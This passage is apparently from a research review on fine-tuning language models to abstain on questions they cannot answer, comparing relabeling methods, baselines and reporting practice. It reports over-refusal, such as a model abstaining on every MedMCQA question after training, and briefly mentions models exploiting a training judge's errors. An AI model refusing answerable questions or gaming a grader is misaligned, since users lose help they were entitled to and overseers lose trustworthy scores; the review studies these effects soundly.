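| SciQ | 40% | 26% | 14% |

On SciQ, exact match labels almost three times as many questions unknown as the judge model does. Much of the difference comes from correct answers that exact match rejects because their wording differs from the reference answer. In a check against one human annotator, exact match gave the same label on 63% of answers in one dataset and 71% in another, while the judge model did so on 93% and 94%.

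After training on labels from exact match, the model put the marker on 19% of its correct SciQ answers, compared with 4% after training on labels from the judge. The description "unknown if all five answers are wrong" alone would leave out the grading method, which produced this difference.

In reinforcement learning, the reward for abstaining sets how likely an answer must be to be correct before a model should give it. If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, this threshold is (1 + r)/2, which is 50% for r = 0 and 65% for r = 0.3. But Jha and colleagues got very different amounts of abstention from the same reward. On MedMCQA with r = 0, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct abstained on 78% of questions and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on 16%. With r = 0.3, the rates were 100% and 41%. Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly, so it should abstain less, but that can't explain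 why Granite abstained on every question, since it had answered 47% correctly before training.

Abstention can also change abruptly with the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained separate TruthRL models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with abstention rewards between −1 and 0. At −1, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, where a model should abstain only if it is less than 5% likely to be right, coverage fell sharply on all three datasets, and higher rewards changed it little. So readers cannot infer how often training reinforced abstention, even from the exact reward. Reporting the abstention rate throughout training would be more informative.

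The relabeled baseline in the TruthRL paper has the same problem. Wei and colleagues state their cutoff precisely but not how many questions they relabeled. The effect of relabeling varied widely. The relabeled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 53% of test questions without retrieval and 89% with it. Retrieved text makes more questions answerable, so the number of "I don't know" labels may also have fallen, but the paper doesn't give the counts needed to check this. The code for TruthRL, *R-Tuning* and CRaFT is public and might supply some of the missing numbers.

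### Three earlier papers on relabeling

Three papers from 2023 and 2024 established much of the current practice, and they show how far apart reasonable cutoffs can be.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sample ten answers to each TriviaQA training question. In their simplest method, the model learns to abstain if none of the ten is correct. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also sample ten answers to TriviaQA questions, but by default they count a question as known only if all ten are correct. A question that the model gets right five times out of ten is therefore known in the first study and unknown in the second. Both papers fully disclose their rules and describe the result as teaching a model to recognize what it does not know.

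The baseline in *Alignment for Honesty* is unusually closely matched to the main method. Both train on the same questions, but the baseline uses the gold answer wherever the main method uses an abstention. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing unknown facts with abstentions. Like the comparison in *R-Tuning*, it can't show whether that effect depends on the abstentions being on the unknown questions.

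Cheng and colleagues built a separate dataset, called an Idk dataset, for each model they studied. As a partial control, they also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the datasets built for two other models. The borrowed labels still reflect which questions are hard for language models in general, but they are less closely tied to which ones Llama-2 can answer. Llama-2 did worse with the borrowed labels than with its own, which suggests that the match between labels and model matters. This comparison is weaker evidence than one with random labels would be, because the datasets also differ in how many abstentions they contain.

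Zhu and colleagues cite a drop in accuracy after training with this kind of strict cutoff, from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions. They call this over-refusal, and CRaFT is an attempt to reduce it.

Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations of Large Language Models via Knowledge Consistent Alignment*, use general instructions instead of trivia. A stronger model writes down the knowledge an answer requires and turns it into a multiple-choice test for the base model. If the base model does badly, the researchers either discard the example, replace its answer with a refusal, or add the missing knowledge to the prompt. The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on the unchanged data.

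All three treatments use the same test to identify unfamiliar examples, so comparing them shows what difference the choice of treatment makes. Comparing them with the ordinary baseline is less informative because discarding examples also shrinks the dataset, refusals lower coverage, and added knowledge lengthens the prompts. Accounting for these side effects would require a separate control for each treatment, such as discarding the same number of examples at random.

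### What "*R-Tuning*" refers to

*R-Tuning* has become a standard baseline, but researchers use the name for methods with different training data. The original paper itself contains several versions. The table lists how each study handles questions the model does not know the answer to.

| Study | A question is unknown if | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2023), main version | One answer fails to match | Gold answer, then "I am unsure" |
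| Zhang and colleagues (2023), R-Tuning-R | One answer fails to match | One of 16 expressions of uncertainty |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023), R-Tuning-U | It is in the half with the least consistent answers | Gold answer, then "I am unsure" |
| Zhu and colleagues | Correctness is below a cutoff | "I don't know" |
| Wei and colleagues | All 256 samples are wrong | "I don't know" |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | A judge model rejects the starting model's answer | Gold answer, then "I am unsure" |
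| Jha and colleagues | The base model answers wrongly | "I don't know" |
| *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* | The base model does not know the answer | Gold answer, then an "I don't know" marker |

The most important difference is whether the gold answer stays in the training data. If it does, the model still trains on unfamiliar facts and can forget others, as it can under plain SFT. The replacement versions could therefore both teach the model to abstain and avoid this forgetting, while the original version could only teach it to abstain.

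Differences in the number of epochs make this worse, because unknown facts do more harm with repetition. The original *R-Tuning* models trained for one epoch, while the version in the 2026 abstention study that keeps the gold answers trained for four. The replacement versions trained for one epoch in Wei and colleagues' experiments and three in Zhu and colleagues'. So a poor result for "*R-Tuning*" could have different causes in different papers. The model may have forgotten facts in the 2026 study and learned to abstain too readily in the TruthRL paper.

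R-Tuning-U deserves more attention because it relabels a fixed share of the training questions. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and computed their entropy, which is high when the answers disagree. They then assigned "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the highest entropy, regardless of the gold answer. R-Tuning-U had better average precision than the main version in 8 of 12 comparisons.

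The method doesn't seem to need gold answers to decide which questions are uncertain. Exactly half the examples get each label, so shuffling the labels would give a fair random control. For the main version, readers have to estimate how many training questions were labeled "I am unsure". The number is about 3,260 of the 5,575 ParaRel training questions if the base LLaMA-13B missed the same share of them as of the test questions on the same topics.

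An appendix to *R-Tuning* describes another version. After a first stage of ordinary replacement, each training step uses either the gold answer or "unknown", whichever currently has the lower loss, so the target can change as the model learns. With LLaMA-7B on new ParaRel topics, the resulting model answered 49% of questions and got 56% of those right. R-Tuning-R, built from the same questions, answered 28% and got 70% of those right.

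### CRaFT and its size-matched baseline

CRaFT changes how researchers choose which questions to relabel. Zhu and colleagues identify two problems with labels based on correctness alone. In a static conflict, two very similar questions land on opposite sides of the cutoff, so the model learns to answer one and decline the other. A dynamic conflict can occur when the model becomes able to answer a question during training, but the question is still labeled "I don't know".

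To reduce the first conflict, CRaFT also measures certainty, or how consistent the model's answers are. It keeps the gold answers for the questions the model gets right with the most certainty, and relabels the questions the model gets wrong with the least certainty. To reduce the second, CRaFT briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on examples the model already knows well, then tests every question again. If correctness on an unknown question has stayed level or improved, CRaFT removes the question instead of relabeling it.

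This rehearsal step gives direct evidence that labels can be out of date almost immediately. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, correctness improved on 69% of the MMLU questions that had started below 0.5, but on only 12% of such TriviaQA questions. The MMLU measure is more sensitive, because it is the probability of the right letter and even a tiny increase counts as an improvement. Correctness on TriviaQA is the share of correct answers among ten samples.

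The baseline, Van-Tuning, trains on the same number of examples as CRaFT (5,000 from MMLU or 10,000 from TriviaQA), chosen at random with their gold answers unchanged. Matching the number of examples rules out the possibility that the curated model did better because it trained on less data, which many comparisons leave open.

CRaFT and Van-Tuning trained on very different numbers of facts. CRaFT relabels four examples for every one it leaves unchanged, so on TriviaQA it should have had 2,000 gold answers and 8,000 abstentions. Van-Tuning had 10,000 gold answers, many of them presumably unknown to the model. CRaFT's training prompt also included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, while Van-Tuning's did not. At test time, both models got the prompt that allows abstention.

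The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Coverage and risk are calculated from the reported shares of correct and wrong answers. "Correctness only" is the simpler replacement method that Zhu and colleagues treat as *R-Tuning*.

| Training | MMLU: coverage | MMLU: risk | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| None, prompt allows abstention | 67% | 25% | 75% | 28% |
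| Van-Tuning | 100% | 31% | 93% | 41% |
| Correctness only | 86% | 25% | 59% | 23% |
| CRaFT without certainty | 81% | 23% | 54% | 21% |
| CRaFT without the rehearsal step | 73% | 21% | 67% | 27% |
| CRaFT | 63% | 15% | 54% | 20% |

Van-Tuning is a weak baseline on TriviaQA because it lowered the model's accuracy from 67% to 55%. CRaFT's advantage over Van-Tuning therefore includes avoiding a loss that a developer could also avoid by not training the model. The untrained model with permission to abstain is a better baseline. On MMLU, that model had almost the same coverage as CRaFT but a risk 10 points higher, which is good evidence that CRaFT taught the model something about when to abstain.

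CRaFT and the correctness-only method use the same number of examples and the same ratio of abstentions, so they are better matched than CRaFT and Van-Tuning. On TriviaQA, CRaFT lowered risk by about 2 points and coverage by 4 compared with the correctness-only method. Removing the certainty measure hardly changed either figure. On MMLU, CRaFT lowered risk much more, but it also lowered coverage by 23 points, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in risk would remain at equal coverage.

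These results also complicate the claim that CRaFT reduces over-refusal. Across two models and four test sets, it abstained more often than the correctness-only method in seven of eight comparisons and gave fewer correct answers in the same seven. The overall score still favored CRaFT in all eight. That score, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, works out to

THS = P<sub>c</sub> − P<sub>w</sub> × (P<sub>c,0</sub>/P<sub>w,0</sub>)

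Here P<sub>c</sub> and P<sub>w</sub> are the trained model's shares of correct and wrong answers, and P<sub>c,0</sub> and P<sub>w,0</sub> are the untrained model's. The formula is useful for this kind of audit because the score stays at zero if the untrained model withholds answers at random, which lowers both shares in proportion. But the penalty for a wrong answer depends on the starting model. For Llama 3 on MMLU, one wrong answer cancels two correct ones, so a model can lose many correct answers and still improve its score by avoiding wrong ones.

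The paper needs to state its cutoff, because the counts in its appendix don't fit both a cutoff of 0.5 and the stated ratio. With 1,000 rehearsal examples, 5,175 MMLU questions had a correctness below 0.5, and 3,571 of those improved after the rehearsal. That leaves about 1,600 questions for CRaFT to relabel, but 5,000 examples at the stated ratio would require 4,000. The cutoff may have been higher than 0.5, or the final dataset may have had a different composition. Either would change how many questions the model learned to decline.

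### What developers disclose

Many comparisons start from an official instruction-tuned model or use one as the baseline. Developers often curate these models' training data too, and some disclose more about it than others.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the most explicit knowledge test. The team used Llama 3 to write questions about passages from its pretraining data, so the questions covered facts the model had seen. Llama 3 then generated several answers to each question and checked them against the original passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the team relabeled the question by using a refusal as the training answer. The team states that training after pretraining should align a model with what it already knows instead of adding knowledge.

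Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar procedure for trivia questions. The team ran Phi-4 several times on each question to estimate how often it was right. For SFT, they used a correct answer if the model was usually right and a refusal if it was usually wrong. They also added invented questions that the model should always decline, and built preference pairs that favored a correct answer over a refusal or a refusal over a wrong answer. During this training, wrong answers on the SimpleQA benchmark became much rarer, abstentions became much more common, and the share of correct answers fell.

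Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions data meant to reduce hallucination by encouraging hedging and refusals, and says that this data improved factuality without harming other abilities. It does not describe a test of what the model knows.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the smaller models first on answers from larger Qwen models. The small models then wrote their own answers and learned to match the larger models' predictions on that text. The report does not mention a filter for facts the small models do not know.

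The Allen Institute for AI published the post-training data for Olmo 3 (2025). Researchers can use this data to build a matched baseline, though the official model isn't one itself. They can test which examples the base model knows, curate the data themselves, and train the base model separately on the original and curated data in the same way.

Meta's disclosure matters for several of the studies in the table. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a starting model in both the TruthRL paper and the 2026 abstention study, and researchers often call it "untrained" because they have not trained it further. But if Meta's description applies to this model, it had already learned to refuse some questions based on what it knew. That might help explain why it refused 83% of the short questions in *HalluLens*. The abstentions that TruthRL reinforces may then also come partly from Meta's relabeling, and a base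 model without that training might abstain too rarely for TruthRL to work.

An official model is an even less controlled baseline if the researchers trained their own model from the same base model, a problem Becker and colleagues acknowledged in their comparison with Qwen 3 Instruct. If Qwen 3 Instruct hallucinates less, readers can't tell whether it saw more facts, learned to write shorter answers or had better training. If it hallucinates more, Becker and colleagues' curation may have helped their model, or Alibaba's later training may have encouraged more detailed answers.

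Models from different developers also differ in size and pretraining. Wei and colleagues compare a TruthRL-trained Llama-3.3-70B with OpenAI's GPT-5 and report that, averaged over four benchmarks, the Llama model answered 21.0% of questions wrongly and GPT-5 28.3%. Based on the reported scores, the Llama model answered about 72% of the questions and GPT-5 about 93%. Risk, the share of answers that were wrong, was therefore almost the same, at 29% and 30%, but the Llama model answered 51% of all questions correctly, compared with 65% for GPT-5.

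## How to build a baseline that matches the curation

The right baseline depends on whether researchers want to make a claim about a whole pipeline, a single curation step, a training objective, or a model's ability to choose when to abstain.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| The pipeline works better than ordinary training | The pipeline, against plain SFT on the raw data with the best stopping point |
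| A curation step reduces errors | One objective on three datasets: curated, raw, and with the step applied at random |
| A training objective reduces errors | Both objectives on the same data, preferably once raw and once curated |
| The model has learned when to abstain | The trained model, against a model trained only for accuracy on the same questions, at equal coverage |

The baseline in the last row is TAPS, which Zhang and colleagues used in their 2026 abstention study.

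One paper can make several of these claims. If researchers train with a new loss on filtered data and say the resulting model recognizes its own limits, they need the comparisons in the last three rows.

### An example with 10,000 questions

Suppose a developer has 10,000 short factual questions with gold answers, and the base model doesn't know 36% of them, the share that Gekhman and colleagues found in EntityQuestions. That makes 6,400 known and 3,600 unknown examples. Five training runs, or arms, cover filtering and relabeling:

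| Arm | Gold answers to known questions | Gold answers to unknown questions | "I don't know" on known questions | "I don't know" on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6,400 | 3,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered | 6,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random removal | 4,096 | 2,304 | 0 | 0 |
| Relabeled | 6,400 | 0 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Random relabeling | 4,096 | 2,304 | 2,304 | 1,296 |

Removing 3,600 examples at random leaves 6,400, of which on average 2,304 (36%) are still unknown to the model. Relabeling 3,600 at random puts "I don't know" on an average of 2,304 questions the model could have answered.

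Each comparison between two arms estimates a different effect:

| Comparison | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|
| Random removal, against raw | The effect of having 3,600 fewer examples |
| Filtered, against random removal | The effect of removing the unknown examples instead of random ones |
| Random relabeling, against raw | The effect of training on 3,600 abstentions in random places |
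| Relabeled, against random relabeling | The effect of putting the abstentions on the unknown questions |
| Relabeled, against filtered | The effect of adding abstentions to the same 6,400 gold answers |

The filtered arm has 2,304 fewer unknown examples and 2,304 more known ones than the random-removal arm, and either difference could improve the model. An additional run trained on only the random-removal arm's 4,096 known examples would separate the two effects. Comparing it with the random-removal arm shows the harm from the unknown examples, and comparing it with the filtered arm shows the benefit of more known ones.

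The relabeled arm contains no unknown facts, while the random-relabeling arm still trains on 2,304 of them, so some of the relabeled arm's advantage could come from less forgetting. Dropping those 2,304 examples from the random arm removes this difference.

Random removal should also take the same number of examples from each type of question as the filter does. In Gekhman and colleagues' training pool, the model didn't know 53% of the birthplaces but only 5% of the answers to "Which country is [E] located in?" A filter would remove more than half of the birthplace questions and almost none of the country questions, which could affect the scores by changing the mix. With their counts, about 43% of the randomly removed examples would be unknown if the question types were matched, instead of 34%. This makes the control more like the filter, so the difference between them will probably be smaller.

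Greedy decoding can make random relabeling look better than it should. A model that fits the data well learns to give "I don't know" a probability of about 36% on every question and to spread the other 64% over possible answers. With greedy decoding, it then abstains whenever no single answer has a probability above 36%, which happens mostly on unfamiliar questions. In effect, the model answers only if it was originally more than 56% confident in one answer (0.36/0.64), so its abstentions are selective even though the labels were random. This might help explain why random labels raised accuracy on answered questions in the MATH experiment by Jha and colleagues. Researchers can check for the problem by sampling several answers or recording the probability of an abstention.

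### Adding self-generated answers

Two more arms use the model's own answers to the same 10,000 questions. One keeps all the answers, and the other keeps only those that pass a check. Comparing the unfiltered arm with the raw arm gives the total effect of replacing gold answers. Comparing the two self-generated arms gives the effect of the check, but only if a further run removes the same number of answers at random.

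The check may leave a much smaller dataset than the knowledge filter does. With greedy answers, all 2,400 HighlyKnown questions would pass, along with some of the 2,300 MaybeKnown ones. That would leave between 2,400 and 4,700 answers, compared with 6,400 examples in the filtered arm. A fair gold baseline would use gold answers to the questions that pass.

For short questions, that baseline would be almost identical to the self-generated arm. If the model's answer and the gold answer are both "Ernest Holmes", the two arms train on the same text, and self-generation only makes the filter stricter. The comparison is only informative for long answers or answers with reasoning. For those, researchers can cross the source of the text with the filter and keep the number of claims equal, as *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* did.

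### Crossing the data with the objective

To find out what a new objective contributes, researchers need to train a model with each combination of data and objective. The table shows invented hallucination rates for three cases. In each case, the new objective on filtered data beats plain SFT on raw data by 16 points.

| Training | Either change is enough | Each change adds its own gain | Both changes are needed |
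|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT, raw data | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Plain SFT, filtered data | 25% | 32% | 39% |
| New loss, raw data | 25% | 32% | 39% |
| New loss, filtered data | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Across the three cases, the new loss would appear to add 1, 8 or 15 points if tested only on filtered data, and 15, 8 or 1 if tested only on raw data. In the first case, a researcher who tested only on filtered data would conclude that the loss is nearly useless, even though it could replace the filter.

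The interaction measures how much the effect of the loss depends on the data. It is the change in score from plain SFT to the new loss on filtered data, minus the same change on raw data. In the three cases, it is +14, 0 and −14 points. Because it combines four noisy scores instead of two, measuring it as precisely as a simple difference takes about twice as many repetitions.

Such interactions do occur. Becker and colleagues included refusals in their training data, and these had a large effect only when the other answers contained no unknown claims. But sometimes the effect of the data carries over from one kind of training to another. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compared three general mixtures of training data on overall quality, not hallucination, and the mixture that gave the best models after SFT also gave the best models after a further round of DPO.

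### A large comparison of training objectives

Research on preference training offers a precedent for matched comparisons. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, put 51 training algorithms into one codebase and did about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models. In the most closely matched part, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K math problems with DPO and 19 of its variants, five times each. After correction for the 19 tests, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse.

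This suggests that some published gains from new losses would disappear against a matched baseline, although the evidence is weaker than the headline result implies. The best variant scored 4.1 points above DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 missed the corrected significance threshold of 0.0026. That doesn't show that the variant has no benefit. Li also used the same learning rate for all the methods, which may have suited some better than others.

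The same study's comparison of SFT and DPO is confounded by unmatched training data, which a shared codebase does not prevent. The SFT model trained on gold solutions, while the preference methods trained on pairs of the model's own solutions. At 7 billion parameters, SFT improved the starting model by 0.6 points and DPO improved it by 8.0. The difference could come from the objective, the source of the text, or both.

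The ranking also changed with model size. SimPO was the weakest of the five main offline methods (those that use a fixed dataset) at 1.5 billion parameters and the strongest at 7 billion. Li trained the largest models with LoRA and the smaller ones with full fine-tuning, so the training technique could have caused the reversal. Li compared the two techniques at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, but did not try full fine-tuning at 7 billion, so it remains unknown whether the technique's effect depends on model size.

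### What else must be equal or reported

When datasets differ in size, researchers can match the number of epochs or update steps, but not both. At 32 examples per step, five epochs take about 1,563 steps on the raw data and 1,000 on the filtered data. If the filtered model also trains for 1,563 steps, it goes through each example almost eight times. A baseline trained on randomly reduced data avoids this problem because its dataset is the same size as the filtered one. For the model trained on raw data, researchers can save checkpoints throughout training and report scores both at the filtered model's step count and at the best checkpoint.

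Researchers should set the rule for choosing that checkpoint before training and use the same rule for every arm. Selecting by overall accuracy tends to favor checkpoints that abstain less, and selecting by a judge's preference can pick a checkpoint from after factual accuracy has peaked, as in the Alpaca experiment.

Answer length affects the training signal as well as the score. Many training programs average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so a 300-token biography counts 60 times as much as a 5-token refusal. As a result, 3,600 refusals are a much weaker signal among long answers than among short ones. Researchers should report answer lengths in training and at test time.

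An equal number of abstentions in the training data doesn't guarantee equal coverage. Becker and colleagues trained five versions of Recall Rewrite with different cutoffs for counting a claim as known, each with 100 abstentions in its training data. In the biography test, the number of people the models declined to write about ranged from 34 to 66 out of 500, and the share of supported claims in the biographies they did write ranged from 43.0% to 49.8%. Researchers therefore need to report both the number of abstentions in the training data and the coverage at test time.

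Each arm also needs its own learning rate. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) lowered only the SFT learning rate and left the later preference training unchanged. The final scores rose by 5 points for Llama3-8B and 6 for a Mistral model, relative gains of 20% and 25%. Gains this large could easily change which arm wins. A fair procedure is to try the same number of learning rates for every arm and keep the best one for each, chosen on questions outside the final test.

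Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a gap could be chance. Li's five DPO runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If two methods both vary this much, the gap between their averages must exceed about 5 points with three seeds each, or about 3 points with five, to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Coverage can vary far more than accuracy. When *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* repeated one experiment with three seeds, the share of supported claims had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, while the abstention rate averaged 18.3% with a standard deviation of 17.4 points.

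Researchers should also check that changing the seed changes the run. Li found that supposedly different runs were identical because the software didn't pass on the seed correctly. Three identical scores in a row are more likely to come from a bug than from a very stable method.

Finally, the model that judges answers in training should not also judge the test answers. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for the training reward and gpt-oss-20b for the test, so that a model couldn't raise its test score by exploiting the training judge's mistakes.

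### When models can share knowledge labels

If all arms start from the same checkpoint, they can share one set of labels. A different starting model needs its own labels, which *KARL* gives as a reason relabeled datasets don't transfer well.

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, measured how much the labels differ between models. They tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. For each question, they sampled eight answers and labeled the fact known if at least 75% were right and unknown if fewer than 25% were. For models from different families, they calculated the overlap for each label by dividing the number of facts given that label by both models by the number given it by at least one. The overlap was 75 to 91% for unknown facts and 16 to 61% for known ones.

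A filter keeps the known examples, so the lower figure is the relevant one. If a second model trains on the examples that the first model knows, many of the facts may still be new to it. If the two models' knowledge were completely unrelated, using the first model's labels for the 10,000 questions would leave 2,304 unknown examples, the same as removing examples at random.

Sharing unknown labels may be riskier than their accuracy suggests. When one model's labels marked a fact as unknown, another model also lacked it 76 to 99% of the time. But each model lacked 67 to 93% of the facts in each language, so labeling every fact unknown would already have been right most of the time. The borrowed labels improved on this by only 4 to 22 points. If the improvement were similar for the 10,000 questions, of which 36% are unknown, the labels would be right only 40 to 58% of the time. About half of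 the "I don't know" answers would then be on questions the second model could answer.

Borrowing from a larger model in the same family works best. Of the facts that Gemma-4-31B did not know, 98% were also unknown to the 12-billion-parameter version. Borrowing from the smaller model is riskier because the larger one knew almost twice as many facts.

A comparison is unfair if the proposed method uses labels made for its own starting model and the baseline uses labels made for a different model. It is also unfair to give two different starting models labels made for only one of them and attribute the difference in results to the training method.

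The same model can produce different labels under different test conditions. Aijaz and colleagues tested Gemma-4-12B with and without reasoning, and in Arabic the two sets of unknown facts overlapped by 85%. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models sometimes choose "Unknown" when the prompt offers it, even though they can answer the question. It concludes that an unspecified prompt format can affect a test of knowledge as much as the uncertainty researchers want to measure. Researchers should therefore label facts by testing the model with the prompt format and reasoning mode it will use later.

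Test questions can have the same problem. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) splits its test questions into known and unknown by whether the initial model answers them correctly. This is reasonable for comparing methods that start from the same model. If the starting models differ, "accuracy on known questions" is measured on different questions for each model, so researchers should also report results on the full test set.

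### What the controls cost

Testing what a model knows can take a lot of compute. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers to label their full dataset, and they give this as one reason for studying only one model. At their rate of 170 answers per question, labeling the 10,000 questions would take 1.7 million answers.

Other tests need much less compute. Aijaz and colleagues needed about 39 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors to collect eight answers from Gemma-4-12B to each of 1.58 million questions. That is about two processor-hours per 10,000 questions. They estimate that it would take 7 hours if they sampled one answer to every question and took more samples only where the first answer suggested that the model might know the fact.

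The saving depends on how many facts are unknown. A single wrong answer is good evidence that a fact is unknown when most of the facts are, but weaker evidence when 64% of them are known. Partly known facts are the hardest to label reliably. When Aijaz and colleagues repeated their test on about 5,000 facts, 98.9% of the unknown labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the labels for weakly known facts did.

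Long answers require more steps, but the cost can still be modest. Becker and colleagues paid $43.98 for the outside model that prepared their 3,468 examples for Recall Rewrite:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Splitting the answers into claims | $1.98 |
| Writing five questions about each claim that needs knowledge | $27.64 |
| Checking the base model's answers against the claims | $10.92 |
| Rewriting the training answers | $3.44 |

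This is about 1.3 cents per example, or $127 for 10,000 examples and $12,700 for a million at the same rate. These figures don't include the computing time for the base model's roughly 400,000 answers. Becker and colleagues consider the procedure too expensive for large training sets in its current form.

The controls would add little to this cost. A random control removes the same number of claims from each answer and rewrites what is left, so its data would cost about $3.44. A second base model can reuse the claims and questions, so its data would cost about $14, for checking and rewriting. For a lab that has already paid for the labels, most of the extra cost of a matched baseline is the additional training.

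### When the data and the objective are hard to separate

Some objectives need a particular kind of data. *Fixing It in Post* cites this as a reason that preference methods are hard to compare cleanly, and therefore mainly studies SFT data.

For DPO, researchers can build a matching baseline by training an SFT model on only the preferred answers. This baseline uses the same prompts, generated text and preference judgments as DPO, but it doesn't learn from the rejected answers. Any remaining advantage for DPO therefore comes from training on pairs in general, not from its particular loss. To test the loss, researchers can compare DPO with another preference loss on the same pairs.

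To build a baseline for reinforcement learning, researchers can save the answers generated during the run and use SFT to train a second copy of the starting model on those that earned a high reward. Both models learn from the same questions, the same judge and much of the same text. But the saved answers came from a model that was changing during training, so how well they suit the copy may vary from step to step. If the copy does worse, this mismatch could be part of the reason.

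If no reasonable baseline can use the same data, researchers can compare their combination of data and objective with the best ordinary pipeline and claim that the combination works. They should not say which part caused the gain.

### Matching too much

A baseline can also share so much with the method that the comparison can't detect a real benefit. If the method is a filter, training the baseline on the filtered data makes the two runs identical. The baseline should share everything with the method except the feature the claim is about.

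Researchers can easily remove part of a method's benefit by accident. Suppose a method trains a model to leave doubtful details out of biographies. If researchers cut the baseline's biographies to the same length by dropping its least certain claims, they give the baseline a version of the same skill. Cutting claims at random controls for length without giving it that skill. Reporting the full-length results as well shows how much shorter the method's biographies are.

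If a new loss might make the curation unnecessary, a comparison on curated data alone would not show that advantage. The raw-data comparison then belongs in the paper too, along with the resources needed to make the labels.

### The cheapest acceptable design

Three arms are enough to test whether a new objective adds anything to the curation: the new objective on the curated data, plain SFT on the same data, and plain SFT on the raw data at its best checkpoint. Most papers already include some version of the first and third, so they need to add only the second. Testing whether the objective could replace the curation requires a fourth arm, the new objective on the raw data.

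For a claim about filtering or relabeling, the three arms are the curated data, the raw data, and data filtered or relabeled at random. With three seeds per arm, either design takes nine training runs, plus a few short ones to choose learning rates.

If any model abstains, researchers should also compare risk at equal coverage. To test a claim about filtering or the training objective, they only need to fit a probe to the baseline's answers, without training the model again. To test a claim that the model has learned when to abstain, they also need the accuracy-trained model from TAPS.

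A small budget may only cover these runs on a small model, and Li's results suggest that the ranking may not hold at a larger size. A reasonable compromise is to run all the seeds on the small model and repeat the most important pair of arms once at the intended size.

### What to disclose

The experiments so far support a short list of items to report for the method and every baseline:

- The exact starting checkpoint, and whether its developer had already trained it to refuse unknown questions.
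- The knowledge test, including the prompt, language, reasoning mode, number of samples, temperature, grading method and cutoff.
- How many examples or claims each step removed, relabeled or rewrote, by type of question.
- The number of abstentions in the training data, and coverage at test time.
- The length of the answers in training and at test time.
- The number of examples, epochs and update steps, and the rule for choosing the checkpoint.
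- The learning rates tried for each arm, the number of seeds and the spread of the results.
- The counts of correct, wrong and abstained answers, or of supported and unsupported claims and refusals for long answers.
- The judge used in training and the judge used for the test.
- The knowledge labels themselves, so that others can build a matched baseline without repeating the test.
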